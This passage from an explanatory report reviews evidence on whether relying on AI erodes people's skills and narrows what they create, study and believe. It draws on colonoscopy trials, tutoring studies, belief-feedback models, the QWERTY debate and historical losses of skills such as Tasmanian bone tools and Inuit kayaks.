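Even when the doctors used AI, their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved on their own a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for it, or something about the patients or the work had changed.

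Two other colonoscopy studies found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same.

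The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23 to 31 per cent. AI hadn't improved their results, so they may not have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to tell us much about each of them.

The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved. But the study took place at a single centre, and some of its authors had helped develop the AI system. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for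 other reasons, which could hide a loss due to AI.

### Why do the results differ?

The effect on people's skills seems to depend most on whether they take answers or work things out. The Turkish pupils, the programmers and the people solving fractions all learned less or did worse when they could get complete answers, and the harm was small or absent among those who got hints or explanations. Bastani and co-authors found a similar pattern in a three-month study of chess clubs. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for students who received help only when the system offered it. Both groups improved, so on-demand help slowed learning but didn't take away existing skills.

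Complete answers can help, as the cover letters show. A reader can imitate a good letter because most of what makes it good is visible in the text, whereas the answer to a fraction problem shows almost nothing of the method. A chatbot can explain the method too, but people in a hurry may not ask. This difference would explain why complete answers helped with letters and customer service but not with mathematics, though nobody has tested it directly across these tasks.

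Experience is a less reliable guide to who loses skills. The Turkish pupils who did worse were beginners, but so were the customer-support workers who benefited most. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group did worse at every level of programming experience, though even an experienced programmer is a beginner with a new library. INSEAD Knowledge reports that both beginners and advanced players in the chess study relied too much on the tutor. Strong motivation reduced this overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

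The length of use doesn't explain the pattern either. Ten minutes of using AI made people temporarily worse at fractions, while three months of it seems to have made customer-support workers better at their jobs. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. That result doesn't show what happens to someone who relies on AI for most of their work over several years.

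### Can better tutors solve the problem?

If the main problem is that people take answers from AI, developers could build tools that don't give answers so readily. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that learners hand less of their thinking to a chatbot if it gives them feedback on how they are learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring system for disadvantaged students that discusses strategies but is not allowed to give answers. It found that a system with these limits can help students manage their own learning.

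These results are encouraging, but an AI tutor should help people learn more than they would have learned without AI, and in the Turkish trial it didn't. The chess study compared two ways of giving AI help, so the 64 per cent figure doesn't show how much players would have improved with an ordinary coach or by practising alone.

People might not use such a tutor if they had a choice. A pupil who gets only hints from the school's tutor can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. The chess students kept asking for help even though they knew it was bad for their progress. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* calls changes of this kind "band-aids" and argues that developers need to build AI systems with users' long-term abilities as a goal. Tutors that withhold answers are likely to work best where a teacher or employer can also control which other AI tools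 people use, at least while they are learning.

### Does the skill come back?

None of these studies measured a loss of skill, took the AI away and then followed the same people until they recovered. Most tested people within minutes or a day. One exception is a trial by André Barcaui, which *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites as evidence that students' knowledge suffered lasting harm after coursework with AI. This suggests that the harm can outlast a single session, but the students had failed to learn something new rather than lost a skill they already had, and nobody retrained them to see how quickly they could catch up.

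The Norwegian trial comes closest to answering this question, because it tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland, where doctors were still using AI on other days, might disappear once they stopped. But the Norwegian trial has no examinations without AI from the middle phase, so we can't tell whether its doctors lost some skill and regained it or never lost any.

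Longer studies measure other things. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, and the share who used AI for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent. It describes an erosion of skills, but its evidence is how confident people felt about solving problems and checking the AI's work. Their confidence could fall while their skills stayed the same, and their skills could decline without them noticing.

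In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) used records from an online practice site to follow 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, and checked which ones reached international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. Two programmers can therefore have similar online records but very different abilities. The selection process helps identify who has the skill, but it doesn't show whether the others could still acquire it.

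*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest kind of harm to reverse, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced. It is also easier to detect, because people's current results can be compared with their earlier ones. People who never learned the skill have no earlier results, and most of the evidence from randomised trials is about them. None of these studies has measured how quickly people relearn a skill after relying on AI for years. In Lambiotte's model, a return to working without AI depends on that speed.

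## Does AI use narrow what people try and believe?

People can keep their skills and still stop trying different things. Novelists who write as well as ever may all take their plots from the same AI, and doctors who can diagnose patients on their own may never consider a diagnosis the AI didn't suggest.

Researchers studying this question measure the quality of each person's work, the variety across people, and the number of new directions people open up. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten cooks, each working alone, come up with ten different dishes, of which two are good and none is new. With help from the same AI, all ten come up with the same excellent dish, which nobody has served before. Quality has risen and there is one new dish, but variety has fallen from ten dishes to one. Variety and new directions matter most for lock-in, because a population that has settled on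 something too early can leave it only if somebody is still trying something else.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known early study, Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared short stories that people wrote with and without help from AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that those stories were also more similar to each other. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found the same clustering in ideas that people generated with ChatGPT. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4, but they did not compare people who had AI's help with people who didn't.

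*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the variety of ideas changes as more people use the same AI. The researchers asked people recruited online to write very short stories and to explain odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. People working alone suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a cloud drifting past, and an artist rubbing out an illusion. The AI's three sample answers all involved some form of dark matter moving across the galaxy.

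Variety fell most with unedited AI answers, which the researchers generated directly instead of having people copy them. These answers also improved quality most and took the least effort, so people have the strongest reason to use AI in the way that reduces variety most. Variety fell less when a person edited the AI's draft or the AI finished a person's draft, but it was still lower than when people worked alone. Having the AI finish a person's draft gave better results than having a person edit the AI's draft, but saved almost no time.

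The size of the loss depends on how many people use the AI. If variety means the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work, and x is the share of people using AI, then

V = (1 − x)²·H + x²·A + 2x(1 − x)·M

Here H is the average difference between two people working alone, A is the average difference between two AI users, and M is the average difference between one of each. Suppose, for illustration, that H = 1, A = 0.6 and M = 1.1, so two AI users differ less than two people working alone, and a mixed pair differs slightly more. As AI use spreads, variety first rises to a peak of about 1.02, when one person in six uses AI. It returns to 1 when a third of people use it and falls to 0.6 when everyone does. A new tool can therefore increase variety while few people use it, then reduce variety as it becomes common. In the experiment itself, variety generally fell as adoption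 rose.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) objects that much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people hardly interact with the AI, which may exaggerate the effect. Nguyen and colleagues' results partly support this. Closer interaction, combined with a mixture of AI models and personas instead of a single one, preserved more of the variety. The mixture may preserve less variety than expected, because other research they cite found that different AI models also produce similar work. More varied AI output could also make reliance harder to reverse, as it did in the model by Frigerio and colleagues.

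### Does the similarity outlast the AI?

If people think alike only while they share a tool, they should think differently again once they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students over seven days. Each day, the students listed unusual uses for a common object and solved a product-design problem. Half had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and nobody had it on the first or last day.

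On the sixth day, ChatGPT users scored 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they listed, compared with 14.8 for the others. On the seventh, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 against 13.0, a gap that could be due to chance. But the former ChatGPT users' ideas remained more alike. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the ideas were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Both groups had started at about the same level (0.35 and 0.36). A month after the experiment, the former ChatGPT users were at 0.39 and the others at 0.33.

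This is the most direct evidence that AI can leave people thinking alike, but it is limited. The follow-up used one task, finding uses for a sponge, and the AI group had only 31 people. The paper is also inconsistent about creativity after a month. Its text reports no difference, but one of its tables shows the former ChatGPT users scoring higher on novelty.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found that people who received AI-generated strategies for coming up with ideas had less varied ideas, both while they had the strategies and afterwards. On the later test without AI, the ideas of people who had never had its help were more original on average. Battu's model of compression predicts that an effect like this would fade once the help stopped, but neither study followed people long enough to test this.

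### Are scientists studying fewer things?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) examines variety in science across 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

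To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

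The paper says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, which is a stronger claim than its measurement supports, because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could have kept its full range or even widened it. It would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers, so we would need to know whether AI papers are narrower than papers using other new methods. The distance also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across subjects.

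*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar result in a much larger collection, 227 million works from all fields, using a different method to identify AI papers. Papers that used AI concentrated on fewer topics and relied more on established statistical methods. This makes it less likely that the concentration is an artifact of Hao and colleagues' method, but this study also only compares AI papers with other papers.

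The availability of data may explain why AI papers cluster. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was more common in subjects with plentiful data, but had almost no relation to a subject's popularity or funding. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, may therefore get less attention. They also found that papers building on the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers building on the same non-AI paper. Researchers who don't read each other's work are more likely to repeat it. Hao and colleagues compare this to climbers who all take the same route up the same popular mountain, and warn that science could become fixed on "local maxima". However, the papers citing an AI paper covered a range about 3.5 per cent wider than those citing a non-AI paper, so a typical AI paper doesn't lead to narrower work.

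The incentives are more worrying than the 4.63 per cent. If using AI brings scientists more papers, more citations and earlier promotion, they will move towards subjects that suit AI, even if nobody thinks those subjects are the most important. Hao and colleagues found the career advantage even among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

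### How can AI papers be more novel and more alike?

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. It compared about 700,000 papers that used or developed AI with 430,000 that didn't. One measure of novelty was whether a paper cited journals that are rarely cited together. Almost 22 per cent of AI papers were among the most novel tenth of their field by this measure, compared with under 10 per cent of the others. The gap was 16 percentage points after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and other differences.

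Both results can be true. Suppose a thousand biologists each study a different protein and all apply the same kind of neural network. Each paper cites machine-learning journals alongside biology journals, an unusual combination, so it counts as novel. But because the papers share a design, they resemble each other more than a thousand ordinary biology papers would. Ding and colleagues scored papers one at a time, while Hao and colleagues measured how far apart papers were from one another. The samples also differ, since Ding and colleagues included computer science and papers that develop AI, and Hao and colleagues left out both.

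Ding and colleagues' other measure is closer to the opening of new directions. It counts papers that introduce a new phrase that later papers reuse. On this measure, AI papers were slightly behind before adjustment and only 5 percentage points ahead after it. That lead was 10 points for papers that modified an AI model to suit their problem, but only 2 for those that applied an existing model. Scientists who apply existing models seem to recombine what is already known more than they add new concepts.

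The best evidence on new directions comes from a single AI system, AlphaFold, because its sudden release allows a clear comparison of research before and after. In July 2021, it gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Biologists continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Early-stage drug development had not yet moved towards the proteins with newly predicted structures.

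This result fits Hao and colleagues' explanation better than it might seem to. If AI research concentrates on subjects with plenty of data, an AI system that produces data about neglected subjects can draw researchers to them, while one that only analyses existing data would draw researchers away.

How capable the AI is may also matter. In models by Gans (2025), summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work within well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Only highly capable AI leads them to more novel work. Hao and colleagues mostly studied decades when AI was weaker, so their results may be a poor guide to what happens now. But in Gans's models, more exploration can also spread knowledge more thinly and slow growth.

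Some evidence suggests that language models have not yet reversed this narrowing. Ding and colleagues cite research on funding decisions at the US National Institutes of Health, which suggests that applications written with AI are more likely to succeed but less distinct from earlier research. If so, the funding system rewards the narrowing.

### What happened in Go

Go players had superhuman AI earlier than almost anyone else. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became available to all professionals. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Players made better moves after superhuman AI appeared. They also played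 previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more likely to be good.

The evidence from Go suggests that superior AI need not stop people from exploring. But Go is unusual because professionals study with AI and then have to play without it, so they can't let it choose their moves. Go also has an undisputed measure of success, and a player who tries a bad idea loses only a game.

However, the study compared each move with past games, so a move could count as new even if everyone adopted it at once. For example, professionals had long thought it a mistake to invade a corner very early by playing diagonally underneath an opponent's lone stone, but the move became common after AlphaGo played it, which may have made openings more alike. The measure of quality has a related problem, because a player who memorises the moves a strong program plays most often will score well when another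 strong program rates the moves.

### When people and AI count each other's opinions as evidence

So far, AI has affected what people make and study. It could also affect what they believe and make them overconfident in those beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and AI can convince each other of something false without new evidence. People learn from the AI, and developers train the AI on what people say. People then treat its answers as an independent opinion, even though those answers partly repeat their own earlier views.

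In the model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, while the AI forms its estimate by combining everyone's current beliefs. People don't talk to each other. The weight λ₁ is the share of each person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ is the share of the AI's stated confidence that each person accepts. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

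If each of the N − 1 people becomes more confident by one unit, the AI's confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁, because it adds up their inputs. Each person then accepts a share λ₂ of that increase, which raises their own confidence by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is above 1, confidence grows by more each time it passes from people to the AI and back, even though nobody has learned anything.

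With 100 people and one AI (N = 101), the threshold is a weight of only 0.1 on each side, meaning each side discounts the other's confidence by 90%.

| Both weights | What one unit becomes after one round trip | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

Below the threshold, the echoes die away. At weights of 0.09, people still in effect count each piece of evidence about five times, so they are more confident than they should be. But new measurements keep arriving, and beliefs eventually reach the truth. Above the threshold, the weight of early evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Beliefs then settle on a value that depends on chance errors in the first measurements, and later evidence can't change them.

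A false belief can be only slightly wrong, though. At weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply a final error of about 3 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement, because the group has in effect settled on the average of more than a thousand measurements. Even if everyone took everyone else's confidence at face value, the final error would be only about a tenth of a single measurement's typical error. The danger is greater if the early evidence misleads everybody in the same direction, or if the truth changes after people have made up their minds. The model includes neither possibility, but a population that no longer responds to evidence could not correct itself in either case.

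The threshold also depends on the AI adding up people's confidence. If the AI averaged it instead, each person's weight would be 1/(N − 1), and one unit of confidence would come back as λ₂. Confidence could then grow without limit only if people trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that large groups don't automatically meet the condition, because people give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. They also mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, as working against lock-in.

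### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues first simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, playing people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Each copy consulted an "authority" that was in fact summarising the group's own views. On all four topics tested, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. Copies of one model probably agree more easily than real people do, so this is weak evidence of how people would behave.

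The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Focusing on morality, politics and religion, Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured how closely related they were.

On those subjects, the variety of concepts in messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, while it rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. Across all subjects, variety fell for both models, but when the researchers removed messages that looked automated, it rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that some users were learning to use AI for more things.

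A second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version was responsible. On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches. For one of the switches, some other measures gave weaker results, and one pointed upwards. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but four of these falls could have been due to chance.

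Even a clear fall would not show that people's beliefs had converged. The logs record only what people asked an AI system, and someone may ask it fewer political questions while discussing many others with friends. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at some tasks than others, even if it has learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and propose randomised trials, which AI companies could run most easily.

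### How quickly should AI learn from its users?

Two of the economists behind the knowledge-collapse model have also studied an AI that learns from the people it informs. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues give each person only one piece of information, at the start. People then repeatedly average the views of those around them with the AI's view, and the AI updates its view based on theirs. Everyone ends up agreeing, with or without AI, so the paper examines how close the shared belief comes to the average of all the original information.

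Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with an outsider. If everyone's information counted equally, the majority's would have 67 per cent of the influence on the final belief. Without AI it has 78 per cent, because the minority hears more from the majority than the other way round. If an AI supplies half of everyone's view and replaces half of its own view in each round, the paper's formula gives the majority 69 per cent when the training data represent the groups in proportion to their size, so the AI helps. If 90 per cent of the training data come from the majority, its influence rises to 88 per cent. Giving extra weight to the minority isn't a reliable remedy, because when people rely little on the AI, that helps only at moderate levels of segregation.

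Developers who knew exactly who talks to whom and who relies on AI could choose the right training weights. The main theorem is about developers who don't know this. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of plausible cases. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. A fast-updating AI closely follows people's current beliefs, including distortions it has just helped create, while a slower one responds to a longer history of beliefs. The theorem doesn't imply that fast updating always does harm, and the proof covers only strongly segregated societies.

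A related model suggests that checking may matter more than speed. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) follow errors that spread between people and into the AI's next round of training. Let α be how many errors one error becomes as people repeat it, μ the share of information that comes from AI, and δ the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round. Without any filtering of AI output, their equations imply that errors die out if

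(1 − δ)·[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

With α = 1.5 and μ = 0.5, people must catch or forget more than 20 per cent of errors in each round for errors to fade. The speed of retraining doesn't appear in this condition, so it affects only how fast errors grow or fade. If α is above 1, getting more information from AI makes errors easier to contain, because it replaces conversations in which people multiply them. That would no longer hold if people checked the AI's answers less carefully than each other's.

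Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. They assume that there are two topics and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one, as doctors and farmers might. A local AI learns about a topic only from the group that knows it. In the model, local AIs always bring beliefs closer to the truth than having no AI, and replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

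The comparison favours local systems because it assumes that someone has already worked out which group knows what and trained each system accordingly, while the global AI must use the same training weights for every topic. The theorem would not apply to a single AI that gave more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil, provided that its developers could identify the experts and that those experts still formed their views independently of the AI.

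## Have societies lost abilities or stayed with inferior technologies before?

The best-known example of a society supposedly stuck with an inferior technology is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes arrived at the layout by trial and error in the early 1870s, while trying to stop the metal bars of an early typewriter from jamming. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout outlived that purpose. By the 1890s some typewriters had no such bars and used a layout that David considers more sensible, but between 1895 and 1905 their manufacturers began to offer QWERTY as well.

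David gives three reasons why QWERTY persisted. A typewriter was useful to an office only if its typists knew the layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to learners. Finally, retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's layout was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. This is an example of *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

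Arthur (1989, first circulated in 1983), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance could decide which of two technologies takes over a market. In the model, half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers. Suppose that people value their favourite at 12 and the other at 10, and that each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a tally of coin tosses. Once either technology is more than 20 purchases ahead, everyone buys it from then on, including people who would otherwise prefer the other. Reaching that point takes about 440 purchases on average. A could win because enough of its fans happened to come first, even if B would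 have improved faster with use.

### Was there a better keyboard?

David's main candidate for a better keyboard was the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they describe problems with a Navy study in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 per cent faster, compared with 28 per cent for 18 typists given extra training on QWERTY. The study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the QWERTY group's first four tests with its last four. Averaging the first four tests, instead of using only the first, was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain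 by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, also reportedly ran the experiment himself.

In 1956 Earle Strong tested Dvorak's keyboard against QWERTY for the US government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who continued training on QWERTY. The government kept QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). These samples were tiny, but later tests didn't find large gains either. In a 1973 test, six typists were only 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours of training on Dvorak's layout.

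*How bad is QWERTY really?*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, concludes that QWERTY is probably somewhat slower than its rivals, but that most people don't type enough to gain much by switching. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, defend QWERTY more strongly, arguing that Sholes placed typebars next to each other only if their letters rarely occur together. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would have used neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This shows that QWERTY suited the first machines, but it is weak evidence about today's keyboards.

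QWERTY is a weak precedent for the worry about AI because alternative layouts may be only slightly better, and people can now switch on their own by changing a setting on their computer and practising.

Experiments haven't settled whether people usually escape inferior technologies. In an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants chose between two competing platforms. In sixty repetitions they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. But they played in groups of four (HKUST, 2010), and four people can change together much more easily than a society can. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, found that the result disappeared after seemingly harmless increases in the payoffs players received when they hadn't settled on one platform.

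### When is being stuck an avoidable loss?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. The examples with AI are hypothetical.

| Degree | What happens | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Past events fix a choice, but no other choice would have been better | Schools all adopt one of two equally good AI tutors |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than another, but nobody could have known | Doctors lose a skill that later proves vital for an unforeseen disease |
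| Third | People know of a better choice that is worth its cost, but don't make it | A profession stops training beginners although it knows the loss will exceed the savings |

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable loss. QWERTY would be an example if retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard really paid for itself in ten days. Without that claim, QWERTY's history shows only that an early choice lasted.

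Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable losses are rare, because somebody can usually profit by preventing them. In their example, which uses payoffs from Arthur, firms choose between two towns. The first firm would earn more in town A, but 100 firms would create more wealth in town B. Someone who owned all the land in B could spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early firms and recover it from later rents. The owner of A could spend only 1,450, so B should win.

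This remedy may not work for human skills, because nobody owns the general ability to work without AI. A firm that pays to train beginners can lose them to a competitor, and it can't charge society for the knowledge they later pass on. David similarly argues that employers had little reason to pay to train typists, who could take the skill elsewhere.

Liebowitz and Margolis also define an avoidable loss very strictly. They include the cost of organising a joint change, so if that cost exceeds the gain, they consider staying put efficient. By this definition, a society could be permanently worse off than it might have been and still not have suffered an avoidable loss. The worry about AI includes second-degree cases too, since a mistake that nobody could have foreseen can be as hard to reverse as a foreseeable one.

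Governments can sometimes organise a joint change. Arthur's simplest example of lock-in is which side of the road people drive on, because nobody can safely switch alone. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in September 1967. Railways face higher costs because they must rebuild track as well as agree on a gauge. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. Change was possible in both cases because people could still drive cars and build railways, and it would be harder for a society that had lost the ability itself.

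### How could people forget how to make tools?

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians had lost several skills during their isolation, probably including how to make warm clothing. The clearest evidence is the loss of bone tools, which became rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago and had vanished by about 3,000 years ago.

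Henrich's explanation is that complex skills need a large group of people who learn from each other. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies are typically worse than the original by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread of β, and a few people end up better than the person they copied. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

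A larger group is more likely to contain someone who improves on the original, and the next generation can copy that person. If the group's size, N, is below e^(α/β − 0.577), copying errors outweigh the improvements and the skill declines.

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 such learners. A skill whose α is 7 times its β needs about 620 learners, so it would survive there, but one whose α is 8 times its β needs about 1,670 and would fade. This would explain why Tasmanians' stone tools improved somewhat while more complex tools disappeared.

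Henrich doesn't discuss AI, but the model suggests that AI could matter by changing how many people still practise a skill and learn it from each other, or how much their attempts vary. The number of people can be small even in a world of eight billion, but the variety of their attempts, β, matters even more. If β halved for the easier of the two skills, the number of learners needed would rise from about 620 to about 675,000. AI could reduce β if it led people to approach a task in the same way. Better teaching with AI would reduce α, which would lower the number of learners needed.

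In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that learners in small societies mostly copy their parents, not the most skilled person available. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, the link between population size and skill disappeared. They add that a shrinking group could make up for lost talent by practising more.

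Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people learn first from their parents and then often from someone more successful, a possibility Henrich's original paper had already included. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. The reply also cites laboratory experiments in which larger groups retained more complex skills. It leaves the evidence from Tasmania for a separate paper.

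The Tasmanian evidence can be interpreted in other ways. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which may mean people stopped fishing. But some of the earlier bones may have come from seals' stomachs, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Some archaeologists also argue that simpler tools and clothing suited the climate. Henrich answers that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, made sewn clothing, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. The Fuegians also had a larger population and contact with groups to the north.

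The loss of bone tools in Tasmania is much better established than its cause. It is also unclear whether Tasmanians were worse off by their own standards, although Henrich regards the losses as harmful. Tasmanians had not reversed the losses by the time Europeans arrived, and colonisation then devastated the population.

### Kayaks that came back

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had a similar loss but recovered. By the mid-nineteenth century they had no kayaks or bows and arrows, although their ancestors had used both. A common explanation is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. But the explorer John Ross found the Polar Inuit without boats in 1818, so at least part of the loss probably predates the epidemic.

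Without kayaks, they couldn't easily reach other Inuit who might have taught them to build new ones. Losing kayaks therefore made it harder to get them back, which is what lock-in requires. In the 1860s, Inuit migrants from a similar environment on Baffin Island reached them and taught them to make and use kayaks and bows again. The Tasmanians had no comparable visitors for about ten thousand years.

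### Recovering a skill on purpose

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, amid concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

This recovery was relatively easy. The gap had lasted less than 20 years, so many older officers had learned the method, and merchant navies still taught it. The almanacs that navigators need still appeared every year. The Navy could also order its officers to learn a skill they would rarely use, whereas a company that did the same might lose business to competitors. But the new lessons took only a few hours, which can't replace years of regular practice at sea.

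Airline pilots show that people can keep one part of a skill while another fades. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it couldn't measure how much skill they had lost.

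Airlines can reverse some of this decline with simulators and regular checks, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. But more hand-flying will have limited benefit if pilots' main weakness is keeping track of the flight. Similarly, a programmer who practises typing code without AI may not recover the ability to work out why a program has failed.

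### Alarms that proved wrong, or only partly right

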